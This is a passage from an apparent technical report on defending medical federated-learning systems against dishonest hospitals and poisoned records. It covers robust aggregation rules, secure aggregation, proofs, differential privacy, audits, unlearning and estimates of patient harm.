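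### How small biases add up

A bias of a fraction of a milligram would not matter much if it happened once, but training takes many rounds. Suppose that a dishonest hospital adds a bias $b$ to one parameter in every round, small enough to pass as ordinary variation, and that the honest hospitals' records remove a fraction $h$ of the existing error. The error then follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-h)\,e_t + b$$

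and settles at $b/h$. With a bias of 0.04 mg a round, the error levels off at 0.4 mg if honest training removes 10% of it each round. If honest training removes only 1%, the error reaches 2.5 mg after 100 rounds and eventually 4 mg. If no honest record bears on the parameter, the error keeps growing by 0.04 mg a round. The most exposed parameters are therefore those that concern few patients.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks of this kind as hard to detect in any single round but able to break most earlier robust rules over time. Its remedy includes momentum, where each hospital sends a running average of its recent updates. Averaging reduces random variation between batches of records but not a steady bias, so the bias becomes easier to see. However, averaging doesn't reduce real differences between hospitals'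 patients either.

### When the outlier is an honest hospital

Suppose a dosing model has a parameter for children set at 20 mg, but children need 12 mg. Only one of ten honest hospitals treats children. It sends an update that would lower the parameter by 8 mg, and the other nine send no change because they have no records of children.

The plain mean lowers the parameter by 0.8 mg in the first round and by a tenth of the remaining gap in each later round, so it reaches about 13 mg after 20 rounds. The median and trimmed mean of nine zeros and one −8 are both zero, and Krum would choose one of the nine identical updates. Under all three rules, the children's dose stays at 20 mg however long the training lasts, which in effect excludes the patients whose records only that hospital could supply. With clipping at 4 mg, the dose still falls to about 13.4 mg after 20 rounds. A server using FLTrust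 with a trusted dataset of adults could give the children's hospital a low score. FACE's results similarly depend on the target hospital's patients.

The same property makes the median useful against the earlier attack on carriers of a rare variant. Every honest hospital in that example had some true carriers, so the median would keep the carriers' dose at the correct 20 mg. The median can block a false report about one kind of patient without blocking true ones only if most of the other hospitals also have patients of that kind. Otherwise, it blocks true reports about those patients as well.

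Karimireddy and colleagues measured this loss in an experiment without dishonest participants. Twenty participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each digit was rarer than the one before. The table shows accuracy when every participant had a similar mix of digits and when the mixes differed. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

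| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

An accuracy of 80% or 90% can be misleading. The researchers explain that these models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

These were images of digits, and there seems to be no comparable study of patients. The medical tests of robust rules described below do not report errors separately for children, ethnic minorities or people with rare conditions. The claim that robust aggregation harms unusual patients is therefore supported by a clear mechanism and a laboratory demonstration, but not by clinical measurements.

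Dishonest participants can also exploit these differences without sending updates that look false. In the same paper's "mimic" attack, five of 25 participants copied one honest participant's update, which gave that participant's data six times its fair influence. No filter could single out the copies because they were identical to an honest update. When participants had different data, accuracy was 92.7% with the plain mean, which is no defence, and 91.5% with centred clipping. It fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, which both discard most of the updates. A single hospital could copy another only once, so its effect would be smaller, but a company that controlled several members could send several copies.

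#### Mixing the updates first

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and then applies the median or another robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less from one another than the original updates did, so the rule is less likely to exclude honest hospitals.

Suppose four of the ten hospitals treat children and send −8, while the other six send no change. The median of the ten values is still zero. If the server instead groups the hospitals into random pairs, a method called bucketing, the median of the five pair averages is −4 in about 95% of rounds, so the model learns the children's dose. If only one hospital treats children, only one pair average differs from zero, and the median remains zero. Bucketing therefore helps a sizeable minority of hospitals more than a single one.

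When bucketing averages hospitals' updates in groups, one dishonest hospital spoils the average of its whole group. With ten hospitals in pairs, it contaminates one group in five, so the dishonest share rises from 10% to 20%. With four hospitals in pairs, it would contaminate one group in two, and no rule of this kind would work. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a guarantee for Krum with bucketing only when fewer than a quarter of participants are dishonest, and for the median only when fewer than half are.

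*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing cannot guarantee that updates will become more similar in any particular round, because the random groups may preserve the differences. An attacker could do the most damage in those rounds. In the paper's experiment, its proposed alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, estimated the honest average with consistently less error than bucketing.

### The error that no rule can remove

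Yin and colleagues calculated the best that any rule could do if every hospital's patients came from the same population. With $m$ hospitals, $n$ records at each and a dishonest share $\alpha$, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

for a class of well-behaved problems that includes many simple regressions. The left-hand term comes from the dishonest hospitals, and the other is the ordinary uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. Suppose that ten hospitals have 1,000 records each, that individual doses have a standard deviation of 10 mg, and that one hospital is dishonest. Leaving out constants, the dishonest hospital adds about 0.03 mg of error and ordinary chance adds 0.1 mg. Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean comes close to this limit, and that the median does too if each hospital has enough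 records.

This result is encouraging, but it depends on the hospitals having the same kinds of patients. If they do, honest hospitals' estimates will converge on the same value as the hospitals collect more records, and a false estimate will stand out. If their patients differ, the honest estimates won't converge on the same value, even with more records.

A small change to the example shows why this creates an error that no rule can avoid. Suppose the nine hospitals report the same doses as before, with a mean of 30 mg, and the tenth reports 40 mg. The correct average for the federation is 31 mg if the tenth is honest and its patients need higher doses, but 30 mg if it is lying. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any answer it gives will be off by 0.5 mg or more in at least one case.

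Karimireddy and colleagues express the general limit as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \;\geq\; c\,\delta\rho^2$$

in the worst case, where $\hat{x}$ is the server's result, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the honest updates, $\delta$ is the dishonest share and $c$ is a constant. The quantity $\rho^2$ measures how much honest updates differ, as the expected squared distance between two of them. The researchers prove that Krum and the geometric median reach an error of this order when combined with bucketing, and they describe it as the best possible.

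For the nine honest hospitals in the dosing example, the average squared difference is 9. With one dishonest hospital in ten, $\delta\rho^2$ is 0.9, which gives an error of about 0.95 mg, ignoring the constant. If the honest estimates were twice as spread out, the error would be about 1.9 mg. Collecting more records at each hospital would not reduce this part of the error, because it comes from real differences between patients. The limit is less severe when the differences are mild, or when the model is flexible enough to fit every honest hospital's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can still reach the correct model in these cases.

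The limit applies to the average error over all honest participants, so a rule could come close to it even if nearly all of the error affected one hospital's patients.

A dishonest hospital may also be able to exploit a large model's size by making a small change to every parameter. No single change is unusual, so a rule that checks each parameter separately may miss the combined effect. Under weak assumptions about the data, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives the error of the median and trimmed mean as $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the dishonest share, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma$ measures variation in the honest updates. The best possible rules reduce the error to $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For a model with 27 million parameters, the first error is about 5,000 times the second.

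This is a worst case, and the median has done better in practice. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, the coordinate-wise median often outperformed Krum. They suspect that the dependence on model size comes partly from how they measure distance.

### Targeted errors and newer attacks

*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested Krum, the median and the trimmed mean against a targeted attack, though not on medical data. Fifty participants trained a classifier, and the dishonest ones relabeled every example of a chosen class as another class.

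On one dataset of internet traffic with 20% dishonest participants, the models recognised only 1.1% to 1.4% of cases in the targeted class under all three rules. On another traffic dataset they recognised 52% to 63%, and on two image datasets 87% to 93%. The defences' success depended far more on the data than on the rule. The results were also erratic. On the first traffic dataset, models using the trimmed mean recognised 76% of cases in the targeted class when 10% of participants were dishonest, but only 15% when 5% were. This suggests that chance or the way the data was divided had a large effect.

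GShield, the researchers' own defence, kept 83% in the setting where the others fell to about 1%. The server learns what normal updates look like during the first few rounds and later rejects updates that differ too much. GShield relies on nobody attacking during those first rounds, and in the experiment nobody did. A hospital whose records were false from the start would help define what counts as normal. The researchers also chose the attack and did not test an attacker that knew how GShield worked.

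Zhang and colleagues instead propose relying on a few participants known to be honest. Their method, EnCAgg, reduces each update to two numbers, groups similar updates together, and uses these participants to decide which group to trust. It also tries to recover honest outliers by generating artificial points that link them to the trusted group. This directly addresses the problem of the unusual hospital, but the tests used digits, photographs and news recommendations. The method also relies on dishonest updates being further from honest ones than honest ones are from each other, and a hospital that reports the highest plausible dose would violate this condition. Someone would also have to choose the reference hospitals, and updates from other hospitals would be judged by how well they match those hospitals' patients.

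Newer attacks still succeed against several robust aggregation rules. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports an attack that got past eight defences on benchmark datasets, even though the dishonest participants did not communicate with each other.

### Tests on medical data

The Karlsruhe experiment is the clearest medical comparison of the median with averaging. Raggio and colleagues repeated their attacks on the model that turns MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, but this time the server took the coordinate-wise median of the four centres' parameters. The table shows the average error at the outside centre, in Hounsfield units (HU), under averaging and under the median.

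| Corrupted centre | 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (15 patients) | 111 → 111 HU | 122 → 116 HU | 192 → 115 HU |
| B (14 patients) | 104 → 108 HU | 117 → 115 HU | 223 → 111 HU |
| C (21 patients) | 119 → 109 HU | 180 → 119 HU | 624 → 124 HU |
| D (29 patients) | 121 → 109 HU | 207 → 114 HU | 787 → 131 HU |

The median prevented the collapse that pure noise from the large centres had caused. Without an attack, it barely changed the error at the outside centre, which was 109 HU under the median and 107 HU under averaging. Even with the median, the increase in error at the outside centre was still statistically significant in most cases at the two higher noise levels. When centre D sent pure noise, centre C's error also remained about 30 HU above normal, which Raggio and colleagues consider potentially important for treatment.

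Some of the remaining error may come from the small number of centres. With four values, the median is the midpoint of the middle two. If one centre sends an extremely high value, the middle two are the two highest honest values, so the median is still biased upwards. Krum would be even less suitable. When one of four centres is dishonest, its formula compares each update only with its nearest neighbour, so the two closest updates always tie. Raggio and colleagues also note that Krum needs more participants than they had.

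At 10% noise, they describe the median's advantage as less consistent, but it appeared to depend largely on the size of the corrupted centre. The median did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight in which one of the two larger centres was corrupted. Averaging did better in the other five, all with a small centre corrupted. Equal weights would produce this pattern because they reduce the influence of a large corrupted centre and increase that of a small one. However, many of the individual differences are within the variation between patients, so the pattern is only suggestive.

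The experiment also provides some evidence against the worry about unusual hospitals. Without an attack, Centre B had the highest error of any centre under averaging, 119 HU, and its error fell to 109 HU under the median. The error at the largest centre, D, rose slightly, from 69 to 74 HU. But as far as the published description shows, all the centres were scanning adult-sized brains for the same or a similar purpose, so none was as different as a children's hospital would be in a dosing federation.

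Raggio and colleagues used the same random noise against both rules and did not test an attack adapted to the median.

#### A filter and Krum together

In their simulated breast tumour federation, Alruwaili and Moulahi filtered out participants whose updates pointed in an unusual direction, then had the server apply a robust rule, either Krum or the median, to the rest. They report that this raised accuracy under the false-label attack from 82% to 92.8%, close to the level without an attack. The earlier doubts about how they arrived at their numbers also apply here.

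One published setting casts further doubt on the detection figures. The filter flags a participant whose similarity to the average update is more than two standard deviations below the mean. Among ten values, at most one can be that far below the mean, because a second extreme value would increase the standard deviation too much. The filter alone could therefore never catch both dishonest participants in the same round, yet the paper reports a 90% detection rate for the filter and Krum together. Any federation that uses this kind of cutoff has the same problem, because the attackers' updates help set the cutoff.

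#### Defences that adapt to the patient

*Risk-Aware Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2025) presents MedGuard-FL, a system for patients who wear sensors at home. Software at the hospital compares incoming readings with the median of the batch and rejects any that differ from it by more than a set number of typical deviations. The limit is 2.0 for stable patients, 2.5 for critical ones and 3.0 in an emergency, when wrongly rejecting a reading could delay care. The central server then applies a further robust rule to the hospitals' results.

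The tests used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public American database, divided among three simulated hospitals. The model classified patients as stable, critical or in an emergency. Each batch of 102 entries included ten malicious ones, with false labels, slightly altered vital signs or a backdoor trigger. MedGuard-FL rejected all ten in each of the three attacks and accepted about 92 entries. None of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy was about 83%, compared with 87% for an unprotected model that was not attacked.

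The perfect score is weak evidence that the checks would stop other attacks. The researchers designed all three attacks themselves and added checks in stages, including one specifically for false labels, until the success rate reached zero. They tuned the cutoffs to a malicious share of 10% and acknowledge that other levels would need different settings. False labels were also unusually easy to catch in this task because the researchers had calculated each patient's correct label from vital signs, using an adapted version of a standard hospital score, so a false label would contradict the readings beside it. A record of whether a patient responded to a drug can't be checked against such a formula.

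Another puzzling result is that a version of the system with fixed settings reached 93% accuracy, while the unprotected model reached 87%. The paper describes the two as matching to within about a percentage point, and does not explain why adding noise and filters would improve accuracy by six points.

For a medical federation, the main gap in the tests is that none included a dishonest hospital. All the malicious entries came from devices, and the hospitals' software checked them as intended. A dishonest hospital could switch off those checks and send any update it liked. The central server's robust rule would then be the only protection left, with just two honest hospitals to compare against. The adaptive cutoff may also be open to abuse at the patient level, because faked vital signs that indicate an emergency would get the loosest check.

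## How to check records and updates that outsiders may not see

Most robust rules need each hospital's separate update, but secure aggregation shows the server only the combined one. Federations use secure aggregation because an update can reveal information about the patients whose data produced it. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues note in *RoFL* (2021) that researchers have reconstructed sensitive training data from updates.

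### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose three hospitals want to average their warfarin doses of 28, 30 and 60 mg, and the 60 mg figure is false. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 999. One hospital adds this number to its dose and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so −2 becomes 998.

| Hospital | Dose | Masks | Number sent to the server |
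|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | +47 (with B), +81 (with C) | 156 |
| B | 30 | −47 (with A), +15 (with C) | 998 |
| C | 60 | −81 (with A), −15 (with B) | 964 |

The server adds the three numbers and gets 2,118, which wraps around to 118. This is the true sum, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn hospital C's dose from 964 alone, since a random mask could have turned any dose into that number. If a hospital loses its connection midway, its masks no longer cancel, so the protocol lets the other hospitals reconstruct the missing masks.

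The protection is weaker in a small federation. Hospitals A and B could subtract their own doses from the total and learn C's.

The server now has an average of 39.3 mg but cannot detect that one hospital reported twice as much as the others, because doses of 39, 39 and 40 mg would have produced the same total. It also cannot take the median, which would have been 30 mg. A dishonest hospital can interfere with the masking too. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol protects privacy without guaranteeing a correct total, so a participant that uses inconsistent masks can make the result arbitrary.

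The server can still test the combined update and the finished model. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several defences that need only these, including one that trains separate models on random groups of participants and combines their predictions by vote. If ten hospitals formed five pairs, one dishonest hospital could corrupt only one of the five votes. But each model would learn from only two hospitals' patients, which defeats much of the purpose of a federation.

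### Proofs about a hidden update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In RoFL, the statement is that an update is no larger than a set limit:

1. The server sets the limit. In most of the experiments it was 1.5 times the median size that participants reported, and a few false reports can't move a median far.
2. Each hospital sends a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server can't read the number and the hospital can't change it later.
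3. The hospital attaches a proof that the committed numbers obey the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs and combines the commitments to recover the sum.

The main part of a commitment to a number $w$ with mask $r$ is $g^{w}h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public values chosen so that nobody can feasibly work backwards to $w$. Multiplying two commitments gives

$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2}=g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

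which is a commitment to the sum. The server can therefore open the combined envelope once it knows the sum of the masks, without opening any hospital's own.

The proofs take time. Lycklama and colleagues measured how long a training round took with 48 participants and a limit on how much each parameter could change.

| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | Every parameter checked | Random sample checked |
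|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| Photographs, small model | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| Photographs, larger model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (extrapolated) | 131 s |
| Text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s (extrapolated) | 1,114 s |

Participants also sent about 25 times as much data as with secure aggregation alone. In the faster version, the hospital commits to all its parameters before the server chooses which ones to check. If 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, about 3,700 random checks reduce the chance of missing them all to one in 100 million. An attack that changed only a few parameters could still go undetected.

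The computing time hospitals need depends mostly on the kind of model. The full proof for 262,000 parameters took one participant 154 seconds on a fast machine, and the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, a warfarin formula with 167 inputs would need a fraction of a second, and a network with 27 million parameters would need more than four hours per round.

A limit on the size of updates works well against crude attacks. Without one, a single participant out of 30 or 40 planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, and the limit stopped this. The limit was much less effective when the attacker took part in every round and chose unusual inputs. The attack's success rate stayed below 10% on ordinary handwritten sevens but reached 50% after 75 rounds on European-style sevens, which are rare in the data. The attacker could do about as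 well by training normally on false data, without altering its update.

Lycklama and colleagues worry little about persistent attacks because large federations pick participants at random, but hospital federations usually don't pick them that way. Of the cases they tested, the rare sevens are also the most similar to patients with a rare variant.

#### Rules other than size

EIFFeL can enforce any rule that the server can apply to one update at a time, such as a limit on how far the update can be from a reference update. To hide a number $w$ from its update, each hospital puts it in a random curve, for example $p(x)=w+a_1x+a_2x^2$, and gives every other hospital one point on the curve. Three points are enough to recover this curve, but two reveal nothing about $w$. The hospitals can use these points to test one another's updates against the rule without recovering the numbers. EIFFeL corrects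 wrong answers from a dishonest minority, drops the updates that fail, and adds up the rest.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduced the time and data needed to check hidden updates by compressing each update to between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers. With 100 participants, a tenth of them dishonest, a round took 2.4 to 20.5 seconds and each participant exchanged 13 to 132 MB. The checks mostly worked as well as they did on readable updates, but accuracy fell by about 7% for a model with 273,000 parameters.

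The method is faster with fewer participants, which suits hospitals, but very small federations can't use it. Under the condition in the paper's theorem, a federation needs at least seven hospitals to tolerate one dishonest member and can tolerate two with ten, so the four centres of the Cancer AI Alliance would be too few. The rules in the experiments also relied on thresholds or reference updates from a public dataset. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *PoCQ* that hospitals would struggle to assemble such a dataset, because the records can't leave the institutions that hold them.

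The two methods also differ in what happens after a check fails. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object that RoFL has to abandon a round when it finds an invalid update, so one participant could block the training. Lycklama and colleagues write that the server discards the update and flags its sender, but their protocol abandons the round if the masks don't sum correctly. The protocol then continues with other participants, but a small federation doesn't have any others.

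Krum and the median compare updates with one another, so a rule that checks each update alone can't replace them. An earlier system called BREA runs a version of Krum on hidden updates. It took roughly 3 seconds a round with 50 participants and 3 minutes with 250, which was 2.5 and 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL. BREA would therefore be fast enough for 50 hospitals with small updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. In a model with one parameter, a hospital that reported 30 mg and learned that another was 4 mg away would know that the other had reported 26 or 34 mg.

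*Lancelot* (2024) instead runs robust aggregation for image recognition and biomedical diagnosis using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Combining privacy with checks can also introduce weaknesses. *Armadillo* (2025), which presents a protocol of its own, warns that some earlier ones claim to protect updates from a dishonest server but lack a proof that they still do once the checks are added.

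All of these methods verify that an update obeys a rule, but not that the patients in the training data existed. A hospital that lists 180 false carriers of a rare variant can train correctly on them, send a small update and supply a valid proof that it obeys the rule. Proof that the hospital did the training would not help either. Abed and colleagues make this objection to FedPoP, which verifies that local training took place but not that the data were genuine.

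### Limiting and blurring each contribution

Differential privacy limits how much any one contribution can change a model and adds random noise to hide the rest. Its purpose is to stop an observer from working out whether a particular person's data were used, but the same limit restricts a falsifier. The standard definition is

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D')\in S\big)+\delta$$

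Here $M$ is the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one contribution, and $S$ is any set of possible models. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

Let $S$ be the set of models that would overdose carriers of the rare variant. Suppose that honest data would produce such a model 1% of the time and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If we ignore $\delta$, one false contribution can raise that chance to at most about 1.65%, because $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65.

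A federation has to decide what counts as one contribution. If it is a single record, the limit weakens quickly as false records accumulate. Ten false records could multiply the probability by $e^{5}$, or about 148, which leaves effectively no limit if the probability starts at 1%. A per-record limit is useful against one lying patient, but it usually depends on the hospital's own software to add the noise, and a dishonest hospital could switch that off.

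If one contribution means everything a hospital sends, the 1.65% limit holds however many false records the hospital has. The server can enforce this by clipping each update, or by requiring a size proof if the updates are masked. However, a small federation needs a lot of noise. Suppose ten hospitals can each move the average dose by at most 0.4 mg in a round. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 and $\delta$ = 0.00001, a standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3.9 mg, nearly ten times the shift it is meant to hide. With 1,000 participants and the same clipping, the noise would be 0.04 mg. Participant-level protection is therefore much more practical for a large federation of phones than for ten hospitals, which would get most of the benefit against poisoning from clipping alone.

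Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against attacks on rare inputs because it keeps a model from memorising them, but they did not test this and warn that noise can reduce accuracy and fairness. These losses would affect patients with unusual needs, since the noise would hide true records about a rare variant along with false ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list differential privacy among the defences that become weaker when participants' data differ.

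### Checks at the source

To find out whether a record is true, someone has to compare it with evidence from outside the model. Each of the usual checks misses some kinds of false data.

| Check | A falsification it catches | One it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rules | A weekly warfarin dose of 330 mg | A false dose within the normal range |
| Laboratory records | A test result that someone changed in the chart | A true result from a patient who hides missed doses |
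| Pharmacy records | A prescription that no pharmacy filled | A drug the patient collected but never took |
| Insurance claims | An operation that nobody billed | A diagnosis exaggerated in both the chart and the bill |
| Signed device data | A glucose reading altered after it left the meter | A reading from another person's blood |
| Site audit | A patient who never had the recorded operation | A false history that the doctor wrote down faithfully |
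| Limit on records per contributor | One employee who enters hundreds of false patients | Hundreds of patients who each give one false history |

A hospital can run most of these checks itself, and they are a reasonable defence against false data from patients, employees and intruders. When the hospital itself is the suspect, the evidence has to come from a source it doesn't control, such as an outside laboratory or an insurer. Comparing several sources is a much stronger check than any one comparison, because to invent a carrier of the rare variant, a hospital would need a genetic test, prescriptions, repeated blood tests and bills that all agreed.

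Plausibility rules are easy to apply, but rules that are too tight reject genuine patients with unusual needs. A device signature is a code that the meter calculates from the reading and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading hasn't changed, but not whose it is. Limits on contributors have a weakness noted earlier for Kim's audit: only the hospital knows who supplied each record.

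Audits are the most direct check on a hospital. In clinical trials, monitors visit a site and compare entries in the study database with the original charts. A federation could send an auditor in the same way, and the records would never leave the building. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false, a random sample of $m$ charts includes at least one false record with a probability of about

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

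At the hospital with 180 false carriers among 1,000 records, a random sample of 20 charts would include at least one false carrier 98% of the time. In the scenario with 250 false records among 20,000, a sample of that size would include a false record only 22% of the time, and the auditor would need to check about 240 charts for a 95% chance of finding one.

A targeted sample works much better. Every carrier listed by the dishonest hospital was false, so an auditor who asked for carriers' charts would need to see only one. Auditors should therefore start with small groups of patients for whom one hospital supplied much of the data. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a false record. In practice, the auditor would have to check the record against an outside laboratory or contact the patient, because a hospital that invented the record could also invent the chart.

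None of these checks works well against a patient who gives a false history at a genuine visit. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario of coordinated fake visits, for which they recommend looking for unusual patterns over time and checking that the data come from diverse sources. They haven't tested either measure.

### What a shared ledger adds

A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Bhardwaj and Sumangali (2026), in *Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 26 studies, the largest share of them about blockchain. In the design they favour, hospitals train models locally, and the ledger validates and permanently records their updates. They say blockchain makes transactions unchangeable and open to audit, but they also list delays, limited capacity and attacks using fake identities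 among its problems.

The ledger would show if a hospital changed its data after an accusation or falsely denied sending an update. It would not show that a record was already false when the hospital entered it. Because the participants in a medical federation are known institutions, a signed log with copies at several hospitals might give much the same benefit without a blockchain.

Abed and colleagues also use the ledger to judge updates. Small committees of participants compare the size and direction of each update with those of others they hold, then publish their votes and the numbers they used. Any other participant can recalculate a vote and expose a dishonest committee member. The system permanently expels participants only for provable violations, such as copying another participant's update exactly. An update that merely looks unusual leads to a temporary suspension, because an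 honest hospital with unusual patients could have sent it, and expelling that hospital would lose its data for good.

On a benchmark of bowel-tissue images with uneven data, the method's precision in identifying malicious participants was 106% higher than that of the best existing framework tested. Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, so unusual hospitals would face fewer false accusations. However, all five attacks on the model altered updates directly rather than through false records. The committees must also see the updates they judge, so the system gives up some of the secrecy that secure aggregation provides.

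### Whether privacy law prevents detection

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps attackers. To find a group of patients giving coordinated false histories, a hospital has to compare records across patients. They say the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict such comparisons. They call this a legal paradox because a hospital would need evidence to justify the search but can get that evidence only by searching.

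The paper reads HIPAA as allowing hospitals to use records for health care operations, and for research under conditions such as ethics approval or the removal of identifying details. For security monitoring, it cites section 164.512 of the HIPAA rules and Articles 6(1)(f) and 9(2)(i) of the GDPR. It concludes that hospitals face "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". These hurdles include writing a formal monitoring protocol and documenting why it is needed. According to the paper, most institutions avoid large searches for anomalies because they fear breaking the rules. The paper notes that its interpretation is not legal advice.

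The GDPR's text supports a more qualified claim than the one Abtahi and colleagues make at one point, that Articles 6, 9 and 22 require explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or significant effects. Consent is only one of six legal grounds in Article 6. Legitimate interests are another, but public authorities can't rely on that ground for their official tasks, so a public hospital might need a different one. Health data need a further justification under Article 9. Article 9(2)(i) covers public health, including the quality and safety of health care, but only where EU or national law provides for the processing. Article 22 concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Software that refers suspicious records to a human investigator would not usually make such a decision, but software that automatically refused patients care might.

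The law therefore allows some monitoring, but how much may depend on the country and on whether the hospital is public. A federation could make monitoring easier by agreeing on audit rights before training starts. A member could then not withhold its data from reviewers the way Surgisphere did.

### Tracing an error and removing it

If a clinician finds that the shared model recommends too high a dose for carriers, the federation can look for the source by retraining the model without each hospital in turn. In the example of ten hospitals with an average of 33 mg, leaving out the dishonest hospital lowers the average to 30 mg, while leaving out any other changes it by less than 0.7 mg. An auditor can use this result to decide which hospital to investigate, but a large change doesn't prove dishonesty, because leaving out the only children's hospital would also change the model a great deal.

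With secure aggregation, this search can expose the individual contributions that the masks were meant to hide. In the three-hospital example, the total was 118 with hospital C and would be 58 without it, so C must have reported 60. The leak is less direct in a model trained over many rounds, because removing one hospital also changes the other hospitals' updates.

For the pathology scenario, in which one hospital corrupts a model used by up to 50 hospitals, Abtahi and colleagues propose monitoring which hospitals' local models disagree most with the others. They call this proposal theoretical and unvalidated. They also say tracing the attack would require forensic analysis of the model's parameters, which current medical federations don't perform.

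Once the federation has identified the hospital, the surest way to remove its influence is to retrain from the start without it. Subtracting the hospital's past updates, which might seem quicker, can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the shared dose starts at 20 mg and, in every round, each hospital's update closes half the gap between the shared dose and its own value. After 50 rounds the dose is 33 mg, and the dishonest hospital's updates have added a total of about 69 mg. Subtracting them would leave −36 mg, because the honest hospitals' updates were lowering the dose during the same rounds.

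Federated unlearning methods aim to match the result of retraining with less computation. One approach returns to a saved model from before the false data had much effect and repeats the later rounds without the hospital, reusing stored updates where possible. Another continues training with the remaining hospitals. In the example above, this would halve the 3 mg error every round, but a backdoor in a neural network might fade much more slowly. The federation would have to test the repaired model on the affected patients.

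Both tracing and removal depend on what the federation kept:

- the shared model at the start of every round, the hospitals that took part, and their software and training settings;
- each hospital's update, or a commitment to it, signed by the hospital;
- a fingerprint of the dataset behind each update, meaning a short code that changes if any record changes;
- within each hospital, a log of who entered or altered each record and when.

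Stored updates are a privacy risk, which is a greater problem than the space they need. A model with 27 million parameters takes up about 108 MB, so 100 rounds of updates from ten hospitals would need 108 GB.

As a possible compromise, each hospital could keep its own updates while the federation kept only sealed commitments to them. If an error appeared, investigators could ask the suspected hospital to open its commitments, and the hospital could not substitute a harmless update for the original. An auditor could then use the fingerprint of the training records to confirm that the records on site were the ones used, repeat the calculation of the update, and begin comparing those records with the charts.

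## How a wrong recommendation reaches a patient and what can stop it

Stored updates and audits help only after someone has noticed an error in the shared model. By then the model may have produced recommendations for thousands of patients. A wrong recommendation injures a patient only if the software displays it, a clinician accepts it, the pharmacist and nurse let the order through, and the treatment does damage before a blood test or a new symptom leads someone to change it.

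The expected number of injuries is therefore a product:

$$H = N \times p_w \times p_a \times p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients for whom the model makes a recommendation, $p_w$ is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, $p_a$ is the probability that a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation, and $p_i$ is the probability that an accepted wrong recommendation causes an injury that the right one would have avoided.

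Take the ten hospitals whose jointly fitted model gives carriers of a rare variant 30 mg of warfarin a week when they need 20 mg. Assume that the hospitals start 5,000 patients a year on the drug and that 2% are carriers, so the model is wrong for 100 people. Assume also that clinicians accept 60% of these doses and that 3% of the patients who receive one have a serious bleed as a result. The expected harm is

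$$5{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 \times 0.03 = 1.8 \text{ serious bleeds a year}$$

None of these inputs was measured. If acceptance is between 30% and 90% and the added risk is between 1% and 10%, the estimate ranges from 0.3 to 9 bleeds a year. The warfarin experiments only predicted doses, so they don't provide a value for $p_i$.

Estimates of harm also need to treat mild and extreme errors separately. Clinicians are more likely to reject the most dangerous advice, so multiplying the average acceptance rate by the average injury rate can overstate the number of injuries. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong recommendations are mild errors, which clinicians accept 90% of the time and which injure 1% of patients when accepted. The other 50 are extreme errors, with 10% acceptance and a 20% injury rate when accepted. The expected number of injuries is 0.45 from mild errors plus 1.0 from extreme errors,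 or 1.45 in total. Multiplying the average acceptance rate of 50% by the average injury rate of 10.5% would give 5.25 injuries, more than three times the correct number.

### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

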